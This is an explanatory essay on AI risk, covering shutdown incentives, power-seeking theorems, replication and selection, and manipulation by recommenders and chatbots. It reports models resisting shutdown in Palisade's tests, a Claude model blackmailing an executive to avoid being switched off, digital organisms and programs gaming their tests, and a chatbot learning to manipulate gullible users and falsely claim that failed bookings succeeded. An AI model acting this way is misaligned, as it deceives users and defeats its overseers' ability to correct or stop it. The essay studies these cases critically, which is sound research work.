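In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result. In Thorstad's account, it concerns an agent that can try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, try to get it pressed, or leave it alone. If the agent meets six conditions and prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to get the button pressed. Five of the conditions are fairly standard assumptions about consistent choice. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about whether it has tampered.

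Thorstad rejects the sixth condition for agents that care about what people ask of them. When his dog picks up something unmentionable on a walk, it would rather eat it, but it drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general and prefer to shut down once someone has asked it to. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering with the button. Thorstad replies that builders would need to train that particular aversion only if the agent already cared little for what people ask, which is the point in dispute. The two of them disagree less about the mathematics than about what training can be relied on to produce. (Some researchers try to design agents that have no such incentive in the first place.)

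### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The calculation covers one reward function, and a critic could say that someone picked it to make the point. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what happens across all reward functions. They modeled the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as any policy can. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

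A simple case shows how the proof works. An agent can be switched off for good, or it can settle in any one of three rooms. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only where it ends up matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown. With 99 rooms and a different reward for each outcome, shutdown would be best in only one of every hundred assignments.

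Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. They considered every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, if the agent has somewhere other than shutdown where it could stay, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, being caught by a ghost on the next turn ends the game in one particular final state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of scoring the game therefore favour staying alive, including many that are nothing like the real one.

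"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines "power" roughly as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. A state from which the agent can choose the better of two terminal states has a power of 2/3. By this definition, an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power, even if it never tries to dominate anyone.

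The theorem arrives at "most" by counting each shuffled reward function once, as though a builder were equally likely to choose any of them, but real builders try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their results also cover only finite worlds and optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

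They further conjectured that agents that give enough weight to the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises them for offering no extended argument for this. But a program that avoids shutdown is a problem for its operator even if it doesn't gather resources.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency holds for a broad class of decision-makers, including ones that are not optimal, provided that someone can redirect them from one goal to another. The result still describes a tendency across many possible goals, so an operator cannot use it to predict what her own system will do.

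In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the argument account for training. As Thorstad explains their reasoning, training tests an agent only in the situations it meets, so many different reward functions fit its training equally well. Suppose the agent now meets a new situation in which it could shut down. For any learned reward function that favours shutting down, one can construct another that fits the training just as well by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state to which the agent can keep returning. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the new function favours staying on. When there are many such states, each function that favours shutdown has many counterparts that favour staying on, so if the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these functions, it will probably avoid shutdown.

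Thorstad disputes the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, because she has learned what theft is. Today's AI models also learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, so a model trained not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model may have learned from other cases that it should honour a request to shut down.

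He is right that training shapes an agent more than the assumption allows, though it does not always determine what the agent learns. The coin-collecting agent that went to the coin's old location had learned a goal that worked in training and failed outside it. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with shutdown, particularly because a language model has no explicit reward for staying on and no discount factor to look up.

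### The shutdown tests

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In tests first reported in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. As Thorstad describes the set-up, a model had to run a small program to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a notice that the next use of this program would trigger a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

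Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told to accept shutdown even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. An instruction that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2 per cent.

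Thorstad doesn't find the first result surprising. The models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them that the shutdown was anything more than an interruption. On this view the instructions conflicted, and the models put the task first. A 2025 follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind supports him. When they told three leading models that they could comply by asking for the next problem as usual, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. If anything, a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more when told it would be replaced.

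These findings count against the idea that the models valued their own survival. They count less against the argument from instrumental goals, which doesn't require models to value survival. According to that argument, a system stays on to complete its task, and Thorstad himself explains the first result this way. In the follow-ups, a clear instruction easily outweighed this tendency in most of the models.

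Operators still have reason to worry about a stop command that works only when they word it well. Even a 2 per cent failure rate would mean about 20 failures in 1,000 attempts to stop a model. Operators in a hurry, as Knight's were, may also fail to explain precisely what they want and why.

Thorstad also cautions that this was one study of one task, in which nobody risked serious harm. Most of the resistance that remained after the added instructions came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. He reads most of the results for the other 12 models as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. However, he does not expect critics to deny that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones will too unless builders intervene.

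### The blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Researchers placed models in an invented company and gave them access to its e-mails. In the scenario that drew the most attention, as Thorstad recounts it, Claude 4 could work out from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

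Carrying on with the list of problems in the maths test could have been a misunderstanding. The blackmail message is harder to explain that way, because the model had combined two separate facts into a plan against the person who was about to stop it, threatening to reveal the executive's secret unless the model was kept running.

The main objection is that the researchers contrived the situations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares such studies with early attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers assumed that they would know language when they saw it. Many of the AI experiments use elaborate fictional scenarios that seem designed to bring out unethical behaviour. A model that is told about an affair and given a deadline and access to e-mail may just be continuing the story in the obvious direction. The paper suggests testing whether models also waver between contradictory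 instructions when the cover story is innocuous. If they do, the menacing plot explains little of the behaviour.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which examines incidents outside the laboratory, raises the related criticism that the experiments may show only that researchers can draw out a certain behaviour with the right prompt. That is evidence of a capability but not of a propensity, meaning how readily a model would do the same thing in ordinary use. The paper still concludes that the experiments point to behaviour that could become dangerous as companies deploy more capable models more widely.

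Because the blackmail scenario was staged, its result can't be used to estimate how often a deployed model would threaten anyone. But it does show that by 2025 a model could recognise a planned shutdown from ordinary office correspondence and find a way to fight it, without any researcher telling it to. In practice, it hardly matters whether the model really wanted to survive or was playing a part, because a system that played the same part with access to a real company's e-mail would send the executive the same threat.

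### Selection among copies

Selection can make a program persistent even if the program has no goal and cannot plan. Suppose 10,000 copies of a program are running, and 1 per cent have a feature that helps them evade removal. In each cycle, every copy makes one more copy of itself, and then defenders remove the copies they can find. The removal leaves 80 per cent of the copies that have the feature and 40 per cent of the rest.

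The evaders therefore multiply by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 in each cycle, and the others by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The ratio of evaders to others doubles every time:

| Cycle | Evaders | Others | Total | Evaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 256 | 6,336 | 6,592 | 4% |
| 4 | 655 | 4,055 | 4,710 | 14% |
| 6 | 1,678 | 2,595 | 4,273 | 39% |
| 7 | 2,684 | 2,076 | 4,760 | 56% |
| 10 | 10,995 | 1,063 | 12,058 | 91% |

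After seven cycles, evaders make up about 56 per cent of the population, although no copy has changed its behaviour or tried to survive. Evaders reach this share because defenders remove the other copies faster.

The evaders grow from the start because they copy themselves faster than defenders remove them, which is the condition for persistence in the growth model. But the total number of copies falls for six cycles, so anyone watching only the total would wrongly think the defenders were winning. By the tenth cycle there are more copies than at the beginning, and the old method of removal no longer works on most of them.

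### What selection requires

Evolution can happen outside biology, wherever there is replication, variation and a difference in how well the variants do, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett put it. For software to evolve, some copies must differ from others in a way that affects their survival, and they must pass that difference on.

The advantage builds up only if copies inherit it. Suppose evasion is a matter of luck, and in each cycle 1 per cent of copies happen to sit on a neglected machine, whatever their parents did. Their share of the survivors will stay at about 2 per cent. Copies of the Morris worm that happened to skip its check outlasted the others, but their offspring were no more likely to skip it, so the worm did not become more persistent over generations.

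Selection also requires variation, and a program that copies itself exactly produces none. Copying errors occur, but most random changes to a program are likely to break it. The Xerox researchers suspected such an error in their runaway worm, which crashed the machines it reached. Useful variation is more likely if a person releases modified versions or if the program can rewrite parts of itself and still work. An AI agent might be able to rewrite itself in this way, though whether current agents can copy themselves is a separate question.

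Selection also takes time. If evaders begin as one copy in a million, with the same survival rates as before, they need about 20 cycles to reach half the population. If they begin at 1 per cent but only 44 per cent of them survive each cycle instead of 80, they need about 48. They would almost certainly never get there, because even the evaders would shrink in number each cycle, and a population of 10,000 copies would die out first. In this model, defenders who remove more than half of every kind of copy each cycle will win, however much the copies vary.

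### Digital organisms that stopped copying when tested

Researchers in digital evolution deliberately create all these conditions by breeding programs over many generations, introducing random changes and letting some variants leave more offspring than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the researchers who ran them. Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts from 90 submissions for being striking, so the collection shows what selection can do but not how often it does it.

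Some of the programs got around the limits that researchers had set. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, breeds variants of a program and favours those that pass the most tests. To prevent runaway computation, researchers in one project capped the processor time a program could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so stayed within the cap but never finished. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One variant deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores under that test.

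The closest parallel to evading removal comes from Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks could run their code faster, and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations without this advantage confusing the results. He therefore set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and eliminate it if it was faster than its parent.

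At first replication rates stayed constant, as Ofria had intended. Then they began to rise again. He eventually found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, and some had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs. They passed the test as harmless, then replicated quickly once they were back in the main population.

The test eliminated fast replicators that replicated during it. A mutation that happened to halt replication in response to the test's inputs therefore protected its carrier, and fast replicators that inherited the mutation spread. This did not require an organism to understand that it was being tested.

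Ofria next made the inputs in the test environment vary at random, as they did in the organisms' normal environment. This helped but did not solve the problem, because the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test without revealing its advantage, and afterwards half of such organisms would replicate faster.

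Ofria finally succeeded by giving up the separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main population, and eliminated any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could now avoid elimination only by actually replicating no faster than its ancestors had.

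## How can software change the people whose reactions it learns from?

Charles Ofria's digital organisms adapted to a test that changed only when he changed it. Much commercial software adapts to people, who can change as they use it. A video site, for example, chooses the next clip based on whether a viewer watched the last one or left. The viewer also learns what to expect from the site and may acquire new tastes or opinions. Over time, the site adapts to reactions it has helped to shape.

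### Four kinds of influence

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, break this loop into steps. The software chooses an action, such as recommending a video. The user responds, and the response both rewards the software and gives it information about the user. Then the cycle repeats. Because the reward depends on what the user does, the software can earn more by steering the user, and it can do so in four ways:

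- *Coercion* removes options or attaches conditions to them. For example, a viewer has to sit through an advertisement before the video starts.
- *Deception* misrepresents an option, as when a headline promises a story that the page does not contain.
- *Trading* offers something that benefits both sides. A shop recommends a book the customer really wants and makes a sale.
- *Nudging* exploits habits and mental shortcuts without lying or changing the price, for instance by ticking a box in advance.

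Most recommenders learn from clicks because asking people what they want is slow and annoying. Clicks are a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the builder wants. A click shows only that an item was appealing enough to click. Software can raise clicks equally well by offering people something they value or by exploiting a weakness to nudge them, and the clicks don't show which it has done.

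Nudges can work on a large scale. Burr and colleagues cite experiments on 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to a person's personality got up to 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. The commercial gain is large, but buying one more product is a much smaller change than becoming a different person.

### When each round makes the next more likely

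In a compulsive feedback loop, each interaction between a system and a person makes the next more likely, whether or not the person would endorse this on reflection. For example, watching one video can leave a viewer wanting another. A search engine, by contrast, can end the interaction by answering the user's question.

Burr and colleagues compare some of these loops to gambling. Pulling down a phone screen to refresh it sometimes brings a new message and sometimes nothing, and similarly unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines. A designer can build in such rewards, but software that learns by trial and error could also start using them without anyone planning it, because they bring people back.

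Burr and colleagues give two examples of people acting against their stated or apparent preferences. In data collected by Moment and Time Well Spent, two projects on screen time, users spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook, and 64 per cent regretted using it. In a 2012 experiment, researchers trained an algorithm on which news stories readers clicked most. According to the model of BBC readers' clicks, tabloid newspapers were more appealing than the BBC, yet these readers had gone to the BBC. They suggest that the software was learning what people "cannot resist".

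Neither example shows that people are acting compulsively. People who monitor their screen time are probably more likely than others to regret it, and a BBC reader can click on a lurid headline and still value the site for other reasons. Burr and colleagues themselves say that the evidence in 2018 was not enough to settle whether social media was addictive.

### Raising a score by changing the audience

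A recommender can improve its score by changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news site that scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by making readers easier to predict, since their interests may drift towards what they see and those who dislike it may leave. An operator who relies on that score will think the system is getting better at serving its readers when it may be changing its audience instead.

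A program that could improve its score by changing its audience doesn't necessarily do so. If training adjusts the program based only on the result of the current step, it normally has no way to learn that its choices affect the later audience. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive "hidden" from the program. They showed that changing the training method can reveal it, even when the scoring method stays the same.

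In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but gained it one point at the next step. The researchers set the program to maximise only its score at the current step, so it should not have cooperated, and with ordinary training it didn't. They then used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so they kept being copied. With large populations, this often produced programs that cooperated, even though none of the learners had planned ahead.

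Another simple learning method failed the same test in three of five runs without any selection. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so it attributed the reward from earlier cooperation to its current cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The simulation shows that a builder can increase the effect by accident while trying to improve accuracy. It is not evidence that real readers become more interested in whatever topic a site puts at the top, because the researchers programmed the simulated readers to do so.

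They tried to prevent this by rotating the learners between separate audiences, so that no learner could benefit for long from changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not on the simulated news site. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that a standard learning algorithm similarly learned to shift simulated users' preferences in its own favour.

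### An item that people learn to click

An example shows why it matters how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a site can show a visitor one of two items, X or Y. The visitor clicks on X 50 per cent of the time, however often it appears, but clicks on Y only 30 per cent of the time at first. Each showing of Y raises its click rate by one percentage point, up to 80 per cent.

A learner that looks one step ahead compares 50 per cent with 30 and always shows X. A learner that counts total clicks over n showings expects 0.5n clicks from X. For Y, as long as n is no more than 51, it expects:

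0.3n + 0.01 × n(n − 1)/2

The second term adds up the gains from earlier showings. The two totals are equal at 41 showings, and after that Y is better.

| Showings | Expected clicks, always X | Expected clicks, always Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.45 |
| 21 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| 41 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 67.25 |
| 200 | 100 | 147.25 |

Up to the 21st showing, the far-sighted learner gets no more clicks from Y than it would have got from X. It shows Y despite this loss because it will gain more once the visitor has changed.

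A learner that looks only one step ahead can still change the visitor's tastes without planning to. Many systems occasionally try an item that looks worse, in case their estimates are out of date. If this one tries Y once in every 20 showings, it will have shown Y 21 times after 420 showings. Those 21 showings will have raised the visitor's chance of clicking on Y to 51 per cent, so the learner should switch to Y.

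*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in simple cases where a person can change once and never change back, a system that looks far enough ahead will influence the person if this leads to a higher average reward than it could otherwise get. Y meets this condition because 80 per cent is more than 50. But no single planning horizon is safe for every kind of influence, because looking further ahead can also discourage bad influence. For example, clickbait earns a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted recommender may choose it while a far-sighted one avoids it.

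### Has the visitor been harmed?

Suppose that clicks really do measure how much the visitor likes an item. Whether 100 showings of Y are better than 100 showings of X still depends on which of the visitor's preferences count:

| Preferences used to judge | Value of always X | Value of always Y |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 50 | 30 |
| Those at the time of each showing | 50 | 67.25 |
| Those at the end | 50 | 80 |

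Many people would say that the site has given the visitor a new pleasure if Y is jazz, but that it has done harm if Y is online gambling, even though the numbers are identical. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that changing the story can reverse our judgement even when the mathematics stays the same.

People's later preferences are a poor guide because the system may have produced them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate the first step but enjoy the conspiracy material afterwards. A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

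Judging by Bob's earlier preferences would prevent this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes, it would keep him one and try to convert him back if he changed his mind. Relying on earlier preferences can also lead to regret. Another hypothetical person, Derek, wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him after he wanted to stop.

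*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) shows in a simulation how much a recommender's score can depend on whether it is judged by its users' original preferences or by the ones it induced. One recommender scored 7.49 by the induced preferences but −0.08 by the original ones. With a penalty for shifting preferences, it scored 5.28 by the induced preferences and 6.21 by the original ones.

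A reflective standard is based on what the person would want after learning what the system had done and thinking it over. This standard comes closest to what people usually mean by manipulation. Someone the system led to love jazz will probably not mind hearing how it happened, while someone it led to gamble may be angry. But clicks do not reveal what people would want on reflection, and somebody has to decide which conditions for reflection are fair.

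Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the most cautious allows a system to act only if every version of the person it could produce would be at least as satisfied as if it had done nothing. If the site would otherwise show X, this rule forbids it from showing Y 100 times, even if Y is jazz. An operator can ask users later whether they regret the time they spent, which is better than treating every click as approval, though the system may have changed the people who answer.

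### What happens on real feeds

In these simulations, researchers decide how easily people change. Evidence from real recommender systems suggests that people's political opinions, at least, don't change easily.

A 2015 study by researchers working with Facebook, which Burr and colleagues discuss, found that the site's ranking algorithm only slightly reduced how much users saw from the other political side, and that users' choice of friends reduced it more. In a stronger test during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts. After three months, however, their political attitudes and polarisation were not detectably different from those of users who kept the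 usual feed. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a replica of YouTube, in which slanted recommendations also had little short-term effect on political opinions.

These results are evidence against the idea that a few weeks of recommendations can remake a person's politics. They don't show what years of use might do, or what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once. Political opinions are also harder to change than tastes in video. The ranked feed did keep people on the platform longer, which supports the worry about habits more than the worry about beliefs.

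The click example depends as much on how easily people change. If each showing raised Y's click rate by 0.01 percentage points instead of 1, Y would become the better choice only after 4,001 showings, and few systems could learn to exploit an effect that small and slow.

### Manipulation learned from thumbs-up ratings

A chatbot writes a new reply for each user rather than just choosing from a list of items. The user has often revealed a lot about themselves by then, and some builders have an interest in training the chatbot on users' ratings.

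In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user feedback could do. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

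At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour in some way. In one setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that encouraged it. In another, they asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the drug-taking and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

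The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic, so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model's background information described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the first group and sensible advice to the others. This won the most approval, because encouraging everyone would have displeased 98 per cent of users and encouraging nobody would have lost the approval of the other 2 per cent. The model learned to tell the groups apart even when the descriptions did not say outright that the susceptible users were gullible.

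Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. As with Ofria's organisms, the test conditions did not bring out the behaviour, because most test questions do not come from someone who seems easy to exploit.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of making the trip.

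Williams and colleagues simulated the users and chose their weaknesses, so the results can't show how many real users would reward manipulation. But they do show that software can learn to manipulate such users even when they are uncommon, and that a builder who looks only at average behaviour will probably miss the manipulation.

### Flattery with real people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. They gave 11 leading models requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault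 in 51 per cent of these cases.

They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the second, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

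| Difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

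These are sizeable effects for a single conversation, though they were about half as large or less when people discussed their own lives. Participants reported what they intended to do, not whether they later apologised. Every participant saw either flattering or franker AI replies, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from franker advice making them more self-critical. The final paper, published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 people. It again found that a single interaction could make people less willing to take responsibility.

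There is now evidence from real people that flattery by software changes users' judgement, and that users give better ratings to software that flatters them and use it more. A developer who trains the next model on those ratings will tend to get more flattery, as OpenAI found in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw.

### Dependence and delusion

Effects over weeks or months are harder to study. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers assigned each participant a chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other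 people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Other studies have found that chatbots can reduce loneliness, at least in the short term, so the trial does not show that chatbots are bad for people in general.

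*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that users will come away with a distorted view of reality, adopt values that are not really their own, or act against their values. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried this risk. The rate was minimal in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. The 8 per cent figure measures risk, not how many users were harmed, and conversations in which the harm appeared to have happened were rarer. The difference between topics suggests that an average over all conversations would hide the problem in areas where people ask for personal advice.

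The most serious reports concern people who become convinced of something false over long conversations with a chatbot. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) use records of such conversations to study how these delusions develop. Logs are better evidence than a user's later memory because they preserve what each side wrote and in what order. They cannot show how common such cases are among all users, or what the person would have believed without a chatbot. Answering the second question would require comparing similar people with and without access to a chatbot, and researchers could not ethically try to make anybody delusional.

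### Personas that users spread

Some users help a chatbot's persona reach other people. "The Rise of Parasitic AI", an essay Adele Lopez posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, described personas that had appeared in many users' conversations, especially with GPT-4o. The personas often claimed to have awakened, and they talked about spirals, consciousness and a shared mission. According to Lopez, some users then posted manifestos online, along with prompts called "seeds" meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots.

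If this works, a persona can spread without the program copying itself. The model weights stay on the company's servers, and people carry the prompts from one conversation to another. Users also change the wording, so selection could favour personas that make people want to spread them. Users' dependence on a persona could help it spread too. Research on the companion chatbot Replika found that dependent users often felt it had needs they had to look after, and a user who feels this way might well post a prompt to keep a persona alive.

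Lopez's evidence is a collection of public posts, many of them from Reddit. It is good evidence that people posted such material and that much of it was strikingly similar. It is a poor guide to how common the personas were, because it leaves out users who kept theirs private. The similarity also has a simpler explanation than people passing the personas on. Thousands of people were talking to the same model, which may have tended to produce the same mystical themes whenever a conversation went in that direction.

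To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some new conversations a "seed" and others an equally mystical text by an unrelated author, then check whether distinctive details of the original persona appeared only in the first group. They would also need to know how many new users each user recruited, on average, before losing interest. Like a worm, the persona would keep spreading only if that number was above one, and researchers cannot calculate it from Lopez's collection of posts.

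## How can a system come to steer the organisation that runs it?

Only OpenAI, its operator, could keep GPT-4o running, not the people who posted "seeds" for their favourite persona. But an operator can lose control even of a system it could switch off at any time. The people in charge may stop noticing problems, forget how to manage without the system, or depend on it so heavily that they no longer want to stop it.

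### When the means reshape the goal

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, argued that large technical systems often reverse the order people expect when using technology, which is to start with a goal, choose a tool to achieve it, and judge the result by the goal. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

One of Winner's examples is NASA after the Moon landings. The agency had achieved the goal that justified its size, and it proposed a space shuttle, missions to other planets and colonies on asteroids. According to Winner, the basic argument for each project was that the country should not break up such a capable team. Some of the projects may have been worthwhile, but that argument would have supported any project big enough to keep everyone employed.

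Winner described other ways this happens. A large system can control the markets it sells to, influence the politicians who regulate it, create demand for its products, or announce a crisis that only its expansion can solve. He accused power companies of advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy shortage. By "system" he meant the whole organisation, including its staff. When he wrote that a system seeks a new mission, he was describing managers and engineers trying to keep their work going.

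Winner drew heavily on the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose book *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954. Ellul used "technique" to mean any method people have refined for efficiency, including management and advertising as well as machinery. He thought technique was self-augmenting, meaning that it grows through many small improvements by people solving their own problems, without anyone having to choose the overall direction. These solutions often create problems that require more technique. Cars need traffic lights, for example, and traffic lights need someone to coordinate them.

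The philosopher Andrew Feenberg's *From Essentialism to Constructivism* places Ellul among the thinkers who deny that technology is neutral, and quotes Ellul's claim that technique "has become autonomous". Ellul also argued that people no longer really choose between methods, but just pick the most efficient one, which a machine could do equally well. This goes too far, since in 1971, for example, the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner although its builders and their suppliers wanted to continue.

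The historian Thomas Hughes gave a more moderate account, which he called technological momentum. People can shape a young system fairly easily, but as it grows it acquires expensive equipment, trained specialists and suppliers, which make it harder to redirect. Hughes studied German chemical engineers who had learned to make ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure. After the First World War they looked for other uses for their skills and plant, and eventually turned to making petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imported oil. In December 1933 their company, by then part of IG Farben, made an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price for the petrol. The engineers' expertise made coal petrol seem the obvious thing to pursue, though it did not force the company to make that agreement.

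Momentum creates a timing problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission could still have influenced how the country used cars, but it could not have foreseen traffic jams or smog.

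### Who is really choosing?

Many sociologists and historians object that the idea of "autonomous technology" hides the people who make the decisions. In the 1980s, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed how disputes between social groups had shaped the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many other people considered it dangerous. The low-wheeled safety bicycle won as designers and riders settled these disagreements, not because technical progress made it inevitable. Blaming "the system" for NASA's search for a mission likewise understates the responsibility of the officials who wanted budgets, the companies that wanted contracts and the members of Congress who voted for the money.

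Winner had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that nobody had claimed technology had completely separated from human motives, and that even Ellul described people wanting and deciding things at every step. Winner compared the situation to a car that still has a driver, but where the relationship between car and driver is not what we expect. People still choose, but the system has already affected what they want and which options seem reasonable. *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), a later essay by Winner, added that sociologists who study how groups shape a technology tend to neglect its later effects and the people who never had a say.

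The two sides are partly answering different questions, and it can help to ask whether a new head of the organisation with different views would soon make the same decisions. If they would, because any other choice would be too expensive or lose them the job, the system is exerting real pressure. If the decisions would change, the earlier ones were mostly due to the previous head. In both cases, a person is still responsible for the choice.

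### Four channels

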